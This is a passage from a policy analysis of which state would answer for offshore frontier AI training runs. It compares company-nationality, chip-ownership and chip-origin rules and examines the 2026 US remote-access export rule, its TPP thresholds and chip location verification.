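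A 49 percent stake would not trigger the rule automatically, but BIS treats significant minority stakes and other ties, such as shared directors, as red flags that the exporter must investigate. If the exporter knows that a listed company owns part of its customer but can't find out how much, it must resolve the question before shipping, for example by applying for a license. A commitment could also put the burden of resolving uncertainty on the companies that want to do business, by requiring a developer to prove who owns it before it rents a large cluster.

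To make this a test of nationality, states would have to count all owners from one country instead of the owners on a list. That would take much more work, because someone would have to establish the nationality of every significant shareholder. TikTok's chief executive told the US Congress in 2023 that global institutional investors owned about 60 percent of ByteDance. On that figure, even ByteDance might not count as Chinese.

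The Affiliates Rule was still suspended in early December 2026. Its one-year suspension was due to end on 9 November, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it until 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS gave no substantive reason. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects the extension to the trade truce between the United States and China, in which Beijing suspended restrictions on rare earth mineral exports. The law firm stresses that the rule has not been repealed and that BIS can reinstate it without further notice. Basing a commitment on one country's ownership rule is therefore risky, because that country can give up the rule in negotiations about something else.

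### Headquarters and control

A company's headquarters is the place from which its senior managers run it. Moving those managers is harder than registering a new company, so a headquarters test is harder to evade than an incorporation test. The result is uncertain when managers work in several countries, or when a subsidiary has its own office but takes instructions from elsewhere. The US remote-access rule addresses the subsidiary problem by also applying the test to a company's ultimate parent.

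Control is the power to make a company's decisions, regardless of who its registered shareholders are. It can come from voting shares, the right to appoint directors, a loan agreement or a contract. For a training run, the best evidence would be who pays the engineers, who can stop the run and who receives the model. This test best fits the reason for making the home state responsible, but officials need internal documents to apply it, and two governments could interpret the same documents differently.

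### The March 2025 chain under each test

The unnamed Chinese developer in the March 2025 case rented servers first through a Singapore subsidiary and then through a company in Kuala Lumpur. Whether a company-nationality rule would cover this arrangement depends on how the rule defines nationality and which company in the chain officials apply it to.

| Test | Company in China | Singapore subsidiary | Malaysian entity |
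|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Probably China | Singapore | Malaysia |
| Headquarters | China | Singapore or China | Malaysia or China |
| Majority ownership | Depends on its shareholders | China, if its parent counts as Chinese | Depends on who owns the offshore parent |
| Control | China | China | China |

The incorporation test gives three different answers depending on which company in the chain it is applied to. If states applied it to the company that signed the rental contract, the developer's nationality would have changed from Singaporean to Malaysian when it switched contracts, even though the same Chinese company was behind both.

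To apply the headquarters test, officials would have to decide whether an office in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors really made any of the company's decisions. The engineers' work in China, which Huang and Lin describe, is good evidence that the decisions were made there, but that work does not appear in the company register.

The ownership test fails at the offshore holding company, whose owner the register did not name. If the Chinese developer owned that company, the chain of ownership leads back to China. But a friendly investor could have owned it and privately agreed to follow the developer's instructions. The ownership test would then point to the investor's home state, and only the control test would still point to China.

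States can avoid much of this difficulty by first identifying the developer by what it does, then determining its nationality. The Malaysian entity was the tenant, but the company that designed the training and kept the model was in China, and three of the four tests probably make it Chinese. A sensible rule would therefore start with the company that will keep the model, trace it to its ultimate parent, and assign nationality by the location of that parent's headquarters. If someone has arranged the ownership to mislead, the rule would use control instead.

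Companies could still split the developer's role. A Chinese company might pay a firm in Singapore to design and run the training and then hand over the model. The Singapore firm would look like the developer until it delivered the model. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the US remote-access rule covers a similar case, since it also requires a license when someone uses remote access to train models that they provide to companies from China or the other restricted countries. A commitment could likewise make the customer's home state responsible for a training run that the customer ordered.

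### A joint venture between a US developer and a Gulf state company

A joint venture can have two real parent companies, so tracing its ownership may not give a single nationality. Stargate UAE does not raise this problem on the published terms, because OpenAI is the user of the cluster and would presumably keep any model it trained there. A venture that only built and operated a data center would not raise it either, because it would not be the developer.

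Suppose instead that an American developer and a Gulf state company set up a new company in Abu Dhabi to train and own a model. The Gulf partner pays for the computing capacity and holds 51 percent. The American partner holds 49 percent and provides the researchers and the training software. The venture's chief executive works in Abu Dhabi, while most of the researchers stay in California.

The venture is Emirati by incorporation, by majority ownership and probably by headquarters. Control is harder to determine. The Gulf partner can outvote the American one, but it can't train the model without the American researchers and software. If the contract lets the American partner decide what to train and when to release it, there is a strong case that the American partner controls the run despite its minority stake.

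A small change in the shares of a joint venture can change who counts as its owner. If two partners hold 50% each, a test that requires more than half leaves the venture with no owner and therefore no home state. The Affiliates Rule's threshold is "at least" half, and under that wording both partners count as owners, so the venture has two home states.

With three partners, a venture's nationality can also depend on whether shares are counted by company or by nationality. If a Gulf company held 40 percent and two American companies held 30 percent each, no company would have a majority. Adding the shares by nationality would make the venture American, with 60 percent, even if the two American companies rarely agreed and the Gulf company ran the business.

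Wiley Rein reports that when BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, a temporary license allowed most exports to continue for 60 days to joint ventures between a listed company and an unlisted partner headquartered in the United States or certain other countries. The license did not settle how to treat these ventures permanently. For a company with several listed owners, however, the rule applies the strictest restrictions that any of them faces.

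A commitment could follow that example and make both partners' states responsible for the run. Some runs would then be reported twice, but a duplicate report is a much smaller problem than an evaluation that nobody does. Alternatively, the two states could agree in advance which of them is responsible. Either way, the partners should have to disclose the voting rights and the agreement about who keeps the model, because the percentages alone can be misleading.

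If states relied on ownership alone, the 51-49 venture would be an easy way to move responsibility from the United States to the UAE. The UAE would be both the host state and the home state, so a company-nationality rule would add nothing to a territorial one. Other states would again depend on the UAE's reports about a company that the UAE government partly owned.

### What a home state can find out without entering the data center

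A home state's officials can't inspect a foreign data center without the host's consent, but they can demand records from the parent company's headquarters and punish the parent if it refuses. This is a strong substitute for inspection when the state already knows about the training run. The parent has a budget for renting chips, staff who can answer questions and assets that the state can seize. In the March 2025 case, Chinese officials could have looked for the rental payments, the data on the 60 hard drives and the model that the engineers brought home.

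Such records are less useful for checking what the chips were used for. An invoice shows how many chips the developer rented and for how long, but the home state would need the logs to know what ran on them. The developer might have copies of the logs at headquarters, but it could have edited them. To detect edits, the home state would have to compare those copies with the operator's records, which would require help from the operator or the host state.

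A run that the developer has not declared is even harder to find. When a company rents foreign chips, only money and data cross the home state's border, and a foreign subsidiary with its own bank account can make the payments. The data center's operator may know the customer only as a local company. The US remote-access rule shows how a state can find out who owns or controls such a customer. The National Law Review reports that exporters are expected to keep records of whether a foreign data center's customers are owned or controlled, directly or indirectly, by Chinese companies. If the data center refuses to provide the information, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But the United States collects this information to restrict Chinese companies, and China would get it only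 if another state agreed to share it.

Large fines can deter cheating even if the state misses some runs. If a developer gains $100 million by starting early instead of waiting for an evaluation, and its home state discovers one undeclared run in five, the fine must exceed $500 million for cheating to lose money on average. A large company could pay that, but a small subsidiary could go bankrupt instead. The state therefore has to be able to fine the parent, which is another reason to trace ownership up to the ultimate parent company.

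A home state may also prefer not to examine its own companies' training runs. President Trump has said of AI, which his administration calls Super Intelligence (SI), that "Whoever wins SI, wins", according to Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*. A government that believes this has little reason to delay its developers for an evaluation, especially if it suspects that its rival isn't delaying its own. The host has a similar conflict of interest because it wants the investment, but the home state has more at stake, since it also wants the finished model. An outside check, such as the host's count of the chips, would make it harder for the home state to ignore a training run.

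### What US and Chinese law require of their own developers

The United States once imposed a duty on companies much like the first half of the hypothetical commitment. A 2023 executive order by President Biden required companies to tell the federal government about planned training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 affects American companies mainly through shipments of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States from the license requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries it covers, subject to certain reporting requirements. The reports are monthly (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026), but lawyers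 disagree about who must file them. Katten says the American recipient must, while Morrison Foerster says in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the company that exports or transfers the chips must. Either way, the duty is tied to the chips, so a report that chips have arrived in Johor could alert the US government to a large cluster but would not tell it about a planned training run.

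The same rule removed a control on exports of model weights (a trained model's parameters), according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The control was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. Removing it eliminated a possible legal basis for supervising what American developers do with a model abroad after training.

On 20 November 2026, Trump also said that American companies that build data centers in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026) reports that he gave no details of how he would enforce this and said he had not yet told his own officials. Gulf News quotes him as saying that companies could still build abroad if they paid. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers it unclear how his comments will become policy. A tax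 on building might not affect OpenAI's use of a cluster that G42 builds, and it would not require anyone to report or evaluate a training run, but it could reduce how much American training takes place offshore.

State law goes further in one respect. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its definition of those models doesn't depend on where the chips are. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report that covers its risks. So they could have to disclose information about a model they trained in Abu Dhabi, but only after training had ended.

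China's main requirements also apply at release. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public in China a service that could influence public opinion. A model that ByteDance trained in Johor would need the same approval as one it trained in Beijing. But the measures exempt research and development that does not lead to a public service in China, so a company could train a model abroad for foreign customers without this process. China's restrictions on taking personal data abroad apply earlier, when a developer prepares its training data. They could stop a run that depends on such data, but a developer that uses none can comply without telling the government how large the run will be.

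## What would a chip-ownership rule cover, and what would it miss?

If Oracle owns the chips in its Johor cluster, a chip-ownership rule would make the United States responsible for whatever ByteDance trains there, even if neither China nor Malaysia had made a commitment. The rule can therefore cover a Chinese company's training abroad without China's agreement, which a company-nationality rule can't do. It works best when the owner also runs the cluster and deals directly with the developer, and it works badly when the owner is a financing company with no role in running the chips. Owners can also transfer title to a company in another state without moving the servers.

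### Who owns the world's AI chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the United States alone made the commitment, a chip-ownership rule would cover any large run on those chips, wherever they are. That would include many runs by other developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies.

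American companies may own a much smaller share of the offshore capacity. Epoch AI does not track which countries the chips are in, and the owners in Southeast Asia and the Gulf include smaller firms such as Aolani and Humain, two of the many "neoclouds", or cloud companies that focus on AI. The rule would probably need commitments from Singapore, Japan, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, as well as the United States, to cover most offshore training.

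Large chip purchases leave records with the seller, the customs authorities and often a bank. Since 2023, lenders have provided $48 billion in syndicated loans (loans shared among several banks) for data centers in Southeast Asia, according to the Natixis analysis in The Business Times. Lenders also have reason to find out who rents the chips, because the rent repays the loan. In November 2026, lenders weighing the new US rule froze a $480 million loan for Nvidia hardware that ByteDance uses.

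An owner that runs its own cluster can also cut off a tenant by closing its accounts, without touching the power supply that other tenants share. But losing a tenant's rent is expensive. According to a cost model that Natixis cites, a B200 cluster funded mostly by debt must be rented out about 80 percent of the time to cover its monthly costs. An owner with one large tenant would probably act only if its government ordered it to.

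### Chip ownership and chip origin

Chip-origin jurisdiction depends on whose technology went into a chip, so it continues after the chip is sold. If Aolani buys a B200, it gets title and can sell the chip or borrow against it, but US export rules still apply. The National Law Review explains that a foreign data center may need new US authorization to start using chips it has already installed to provide the kind of access that the remote-access rule restricts.

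Nearly all the known offshore clusters use American chips, so a rule based on chip origin would assign nearly all of them to the United States. A rule based on ownership would often assign them elsewhere: to Singapore or the Cayman Islands for Aolani's planned cluster, to Saudi Arabia for Humain's, and probably to Japan for the B200s that Tencent rents there. The two rules give the same result only where an American company owns the chips, as Microsoft does in the UAE.

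The United States can use chip origin to forbid a training run, but nothing obliges it to report or evaluate the runs it allows. States could write a commitment that makes the chip maker's home state responsible for reporting and evaluating runs. One government would then be responsible for almost all offshore training, which would go uncovered if that government refused to join. Responsibility would also move from the United States to China if a Malaysian data center replaced its Nvidia chips with Huawei's, even with the same owner and tenant.

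### Three ownership patterns

In the simplest arrangement, a cloud company buys chips, runs them and rents out their computing power. Oracle usually works this way, and Aolani plans to do so in Malaysia. But Aolani has a holding company in the Cayman Islands and is reportedly based in Singapore, so a chip-ownership rule would also need a test of company nationality. A test based on incorporation could assign Aolani to the United Kingdom, because the Cayman Islands are a British territory, and one based on headquarters could assign it to Singapore. Singapore is the better choice if Aolani's managers work there, because officials could question them and demand the company's customer records.

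Natixis classifies 84 percent of data centers in Southeast Asia as co-location, in which the tenant puts its own chips in another company's building. A chip-ownership rule does not depend on who owns the building, so it is more stable than a rule based on the landlord's nationality. American private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest operators, and all four were considering sales in 2026. Under a chip-ownership rule, selling the buildings would not change which state's commitments cover the training inside them.

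If a data center's tenant owns the chips, a chip-ownership rule would make the tenant's home state responsible for the training done on them. If ByteDance put its own chips in a DayOne building in Johor, China would be responsible, as it would under a company-nationality rule. If the tenant is a cloud company, as Nebius would be at Oxagon, the company's home state would be responsible for whatever its customers train.

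In the third pattern, a separate financing company holds title to the chips. Investors set up this company, often called a special purpose vehicle, to borrow money, buy the chips and lease them to a cloud company or developer, whose lease payments repay the loan. Epoch AI reports that other companies or outside investors share ownership of some of xAI's data centers and will share ownership of Meta's planned Hyperion data center, but it doesn't say who holds title to the chips.

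The financing company's home state would be responsible for the run, even if the company had no employees there and knew nothing about AI. Under an ordinary loan, like Humain's, the borrower keeps title to the chips, but its lenders may be able to take them if it defaults. Southeast Asian, European and Chinese banks all lend to the region's data centers, so the new owners could be in several states.

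| Pattern | Example | State that would answer | What the owner probably knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company rents out its own chips | Oracle in Johor, if it owns the chips | United States | The tenant, the number of chips and how heavily it uses them |
| Cloud company with an offshore parent | Aolani in Malaysia | Singapore or the United Kingdom | The same |
| Developer puts its own chips in a rented building | ByteDance in a DayOne building (hypothetical) | China | Everything about the run |
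| Financing company holds title | Investment fund that leases out servers | The fund's home state | The lease payments |

States could avoid the odd results in the last row by assigning the run to the company that controls access to the chips, regardless of who legally owns them. Epoch AI does something similar when it assigns ownership "informally" instead of using strict legal criteria. A cloud company would then be responsible for a cluster that it leases from investors. This is sensible, but it turns the ownership rule into an operator rule. It also makes responsibility harder to prove, because an invoice can show who bought a chip but not who controls it now.

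### What an owner can learn about a tenant's work

The owner could rule out most tenants from their bills, which show how many chips each one rents, of what type and for how long. A tenant with 2,000 B200s for 90 days could not reach 10^26 FLOP even if every chip ran at its full speed on 8-bit numbers. The owner could then focus on the few tenants with enough chips for a run above the threshold.

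But a developer can rent from more than one owner. At 40 percent utilization, 7,500 B200s perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so a developer that rented that many from each of two companies could pass the threshold while each company saw only half the run. The owners' home states would have to compare customer lists to detect this, and if the developer had used a different local company for each contract, the lists might not show a common customer.

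Power data can help distinguish training from serving users. A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips busy day and night, with short interruptions to save the model or replace failed hardware, while demand from users rises and falls over the day. Fleet Intelligence, free monitoring software from Nvidia, records power use, temperature, utilization and the condition of the links between chips. These data can also improve an estimate of a run's size, but monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip is busy, which can be much higher than the share of its peak speed that it achieves.

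Network traffic can also help an owner tell whether a developer is training a model. During training, most of the traffic stays inside the building, while a service for users receives a steady stream of requests from outside. Reinforcement learning can resemble serving users, but the requests come from the developer's own program. An owner that sees heavy use and few outside requests therefore has good reason to ask about training, though the developer could instead be processing data or running many small experiments.

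None of this reveals how capable the model is likely to be or what safeguards the developer has planned. Encryption can hide the training data and the finished model. Power and network data exist only after the chips have started work, when it is too late for an evaluation before training. The best time to ask is when the tenant signs the rental contract. A state could require owners to obtain a training plan from any tenant that reserves, say, 10,000 B200s, and then use the power and billing data to check that the run matches the plan.

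Some owners can see much less. A tenant that rents whole servers may control all the software on them, and Nvidia's monitoring program has to be installed on each server. The owner would then depend on the tenant to keep the program running, unless the contract gave the owner access. A financing company may not even have a contract with the developer.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) proposes comparing a customer's declared use of chips with public information about its business. This could expose a company that claims to need 10,000 chips for a small online shop. It would be much less useful for checking ByteDance, which has plausible reasons both to train models and to serve users.

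### Chip location verification in 2026

Governments and chip makers have made more progress on locating chips. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known location. Since the signal can't travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the chip's reply includes cryptographic proof of its identity, so another chip can't easily answer in its place.

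In optical fiber, a signal covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers. It can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 45 milliseconds. But it could be in Singapore, Johor or Batam, which are only a few dozen kilometers apart. Timing replies is therefore better at detecting smuggling to China than at telling neighboring host states apart.

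*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that a software system for verifying chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It recommends combining the system with a central registry of chips. For a chip-ownership rule, the registry would matter more than the location data, because it could record each change of owner.

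At the end of 2026, the United States was close to requiring a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to impose this requirement. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed the bill.

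An earlier version of the text would have come close to creating an ownership registry. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed in June 2026 by the Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026), would have let the department verify the ownership and location of exported chips and record each chip's current end user. Companies involved in selling or distributing the chips could have had to supply this information. If "end user" meant the cloud company rather than its tenant, however, the record for a chip in Aolani's cluster would name Aolani and not ByteDance. The amendment also did not direct the department to require a kill switch, so it would not have given the government a way to turn off a chip it had located.

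In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed chip-tracking requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster later said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

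Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. It introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional service. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software so that they could "verify the identity and location of their products" in US government audits, as Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement applies to some of these companies and that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how the audits will check locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

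The software supports H100s, but it can cryptographically prove that a chip is authentic only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. An auditor would therefore have weaker evidence about the H100s that Aolani has leased to ByteDance than about the B200s it plans to buy.

Even perfect location data would not show who is using a chip or why. A location check on a chip in Johor gives the same result whether ByteDance is training a model on it or a Malaysian bank is using it to detect fraud. The cloud company's accounts list the tenant's name, and the developer knows the purpose of the work. Avellar therefore treats verifying location, user and use as three separate tasks. Congress has also considered tracking and remote access in separate bills (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

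### Where the rule leaves gaps

The easiest way to avoid the rule is to hold title to the chips in a state that has made no commitment. An owner can register a new company there and transfer the chips to it without changing anything for the data center or its tenant. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries with lighter rules for the same reason. Basing the rule on where the company's ultimate parent is headquartered would stop the simplest cases, but not a genuine sale to an unrelated investor. Chip-producing states could make avoidance harder by allowing sales only to owners based in states with the commitment, though they would also have to control resales.

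Chips can also be sold during a run. Suppose a developer trains on 20,000 B200s for 90 days, and on day 45 the owner sells the chips to a financing company in another state and leases them back, so training continues without interruption. The whole run uses about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, but each owner owned the chips for only half of it, about 7 × 10^25. If each state counted only the computation done while its own company owned the chips, neither would have a run above the reporting threshold. The commitment should therefore assign the whole run to the state whose company owns the chips on the day training begins. The original owner would need a right to information from the buyer, which it could secure in the contract of sale.

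Smuggled chips have no lawful owner on record. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes a November 2025 US indictment accusing three Chinese nationals of smuggling chips to China through countries including Thailand and Malaysia. If a developer trained on such chips, the last owner in the sales records might be a front company that no longer existed. States could treat whoever possesses the chips as their owner, but they would first have to find the chips. A registry would at least show that the chips were missing. A rule could also hold the last recorded owner responsible until it reported a sale or theft, which would give it a reason to track the chips.

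The hardest gap to close arises when the owner doesn't know what its tenant is training. If a fund leases servers to a cloud company, which rents them to a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese developer, two companies stand between the fund and the developer that wrote the training plan. The fund and the cloud company could each truthfully say it had checked its own customer. The fund's home state could punish it for failing to ask more questions, but if the developer refused to answer, the fund could at most end the lease.

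## How far does US export control already reach offshore training?

Chip suppliers already have to ask some questions about who will use their chips. On 19 November 2026, the United States began requiring a license to supply advanced chips to any foreign data center that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement depends on the American technology in the chips and the location of the customer's headquarters, so it can apply to a Singapore company's servers in Malaysia. It does not restrict OpenAI's training in Abu Dhabi or require anyone to evaluate a model.

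### How BIS treated rental before the rule

Export law traditionally controls goods, software and technology. A customer who rents computing power receives none of these, because the chips stay in the data center. In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that cloud computing capacity was not subject to its rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

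The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened controls on chip sales in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. The rule required exporters to get a license to ship advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. ByteDance could therefore buy such chips for its own data center in Malaysia only from a licensed supplier. But a commentary in the National Law Review (2026) points out that the rule did not expressly address whether chips were "for" ByteDance if a cloud company bought them and rented them to it.

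The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) would have gone much further. It expanded the license requirements for advanced chips and created exceptions for favored destinations and companies. A customer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. Under one condition of the broadest authorization, a cloud company could have installed no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the United States and a group of close US allies. That would have limited how much capacity American companies could move to the Gulf.

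BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 it announced that it would not. In guidance that month, it told exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt site could power about 7,300 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 115 million, nearly ten times the threshold BIS chose in 2026.

The announcement also created confusion about the older requirement, because the Diffusion Rule had moved part of it to a different section of the regulations. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that suppliers still needed a license to send advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) adds that the guidance did not require genuine data center operators complying with export rules to stop using their chips.

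Congress has been considering a bill that would deal with rental directly. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). The bill would let the government control remote access to American technology whose use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). Two Republican and two Democratic senators backed a Senate version (Mondaq, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The bill had not become law by 18 November, and if the outgoing Congress doesn't pass it, the next one will have to start again.

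BIS released the remote-access rule on 15 November 2026, saying that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. Morrison Foerster also mentions pressure from worldwide attention to the diversion of chips to China and from an expectation that Congress would closely examine the administration's response. Much of the attention to diversion came from the Megaspeed affair. The smuggling accusations, which Megaspeed denies, concern the movement of hardware, but they made it harder for the administration to defend a permissive policy on rental.

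### How the rule decides who needs a license

A supplier that wants to ship chips to a foreign data center has to answer four questions:

1. Does the shipment contain advanced AI chips, servers with such chips, or related software and technology?
2. Is the data center outside the United States?
3. Will it provide computing power, directly or indirectly, to or for a company whose own or ultimate parent's headquarters are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo? There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.
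4. Will that access exceed 12,000,000 TPP?

A supplier needs a license if it knows that all four answers are yes. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that they are, so a supplier may need a license even if nobody has confirmed the customer's plans.

Much of the corporate structure that makes nationality hard to determine does not matter under the headquarters test. ByteDance's holding company is in the Cayman Islands, but coverage depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. In the March 2025 case, the Malaysian entity would be covered if the Chinese developer ultimately owned it. If an outside investor owned it instead, the words "to or for" could still cover the arrangement, because the entity was renting the servers for the developer.

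The license requirement can also depend on what the customer does for others. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a license may be necessary if a customer from outside the restricted countries trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in their training, or merely provides models to one. A Singapore firm could therefore need a license if it rented 400 B200s and supplied a model to a customer in Shanghai.

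The 12 million TPP can come from one data center or several "linked" ones. Data centers are linked if physical or digital networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large lease between two connected buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds the rule unclear on whether an operator must add together the computing power rented by separate customers. For example, if three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 B200s at the same site, each has access to 10.8 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they have 32.4 million.

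Suppliers must find out who the data center's customers are, and the data center must screen those customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. According to the National Law Review, the ownership check is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spinoffs. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. This could be a serious problem for Malaysia's co-location operators because they have confidentiality agreements with their tenants.

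The obligation continues after delivery. If a Malaysian operator buys 1,000 B200s to serve local banks and later rents 400 of them to ByteDance, BIS treats the new use as a transfer within the country, even though no chip has moved. The operator needs a license for it, even if it had no part in importing the chips. According to another National Law Review article, suppliers that ship without a license must warn recipients about this rule.

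Data centers that served Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license if they want to keep serving them. Applying by then is not enough. But the rule covers only a "significant volume" of computing power and does not define the phrase. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it probably means more than 12 million TPP.

WilmerHale points out that it is also unclear which prohibition an operator would break by missing the deadline. The rule restricts exports and transfers, and a service that continues unchanged may involve neither. The stated consequence is "future export restrictions", which could mean losing access to new chips. That is a serious threat to an operator that has to replace its hardware every few years, but it would take longer to work than an order to close the customer's account.

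The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications case by case, which appears more lenient than its policy on sales. BIS revised the sales policy in January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. A&O Shearman reports that BIS now considers certain lower-performance chips for China case by case but presumes that it will refuse the rest. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of getting permission to rent B200s abroad than to buy them.

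### What the threshold means for a training run

The cluster that Aolani planned for ByteDance is far above the threshold. Each B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which happens to be the same as the number of chips:

36,000 chips × 36,000 TPP ≈ 1.3 billion TPP

1.3 billion TPP ÷ 12 million TPP ≈ 108

ByteDance would exceed the threshold even if it rented only 1 percent of the cluster, so dividing the site among many customers would make little difference unless ByteDance's share were tiny.

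To see what kind of training fits below the threshold, the TPP has to be converted back into operations per second. For 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Over 90 days at 40 percent utilization:

7.5 × 10^17 operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The result is 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 30 percent utilization and 2.9 × 10^24 at 50 percent. Training entirely with 8-bit numbers could up to double these totals on the same chips. Even the higher total would then be below 6 percent of the 10^26 FLOP in the hypothetical commitment and well below Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

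A Chinese developer would need about 43 leases of this size, all running for 90 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. If it connected the sites closely enough to train one model, they could count as linked data centers. The threshold is therefore low enough to catch nearly any Chinese developer's offshore training run that the commitment would cover, as long as the chips are under US jurisdiction and the supplier identifies the customer.

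The threshold also covers much smaller work. A company could exceed it while serving a chatbot or running experiments that use far less than 10^26 FLOP. BIS intended some of this, since the rule covers running advanced models as well as training them. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low", and it is less than half the amount the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive each year without a license.

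The conversion is less exact for some newer chips. The National Law Review commentary gives the B300 a TPP of about 54,000, while its 16-bit speed would give only about 40,000, probably because the rules use whichever bit length gives the highest figure and the B300 is especially fast on very short numbers. As few as 223 B300s would exceed the threshold, but at 40 percent utilization on 16-bit numbers they would perform about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. The rule is therefore stricter for these chips than their usual training speed would justify.

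### Licenses for five countries

The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries. When it reviews an application, it will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. (The UAE has separate licensing terms.)

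The exemption for American companies depends on monthly reports, which list the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, and the type, TPP and number of chips. These reports could give BIS a fairly detailed record of new American-owned capacity in the region, but they don't have to describe the training the chips will be used for.

An exemption from the five-country requirement does not permit an American company to rent the chips to ByteDance, because the remote-access requirement has no exception for data centers that American companies run. The table shows how the two requirements combine, assuming every customer gets at least 400 B200s for general AI work.

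| Arrangement | License because of the destination? | License because of the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Aolani installs chips in Malaysia for ByteDance | Yes | Yes |
| Oracle installs chips in Johor for ByteDance | No, with monthly reports | Yes |
| Oracle installs chips in Johor for an American developer | No, with monthly reports | No |
| A Malaysian bank buys chips for its own use | Yes | No |
| A Japanese cloud provider installs chips for Tencent | No | Yes |
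| A cloud company in Texas rents chips to ByteDance | No | No |

The rule also reaches beyond Southeast Asia. Tencent's deal in Japan involves 15,000 B200s with about 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold. Japan is an American ally and is not one of the five countries, but the cloud provider there could still need a US license to keep serving Tencent.

### Did the 2023 rule already forbid rental?

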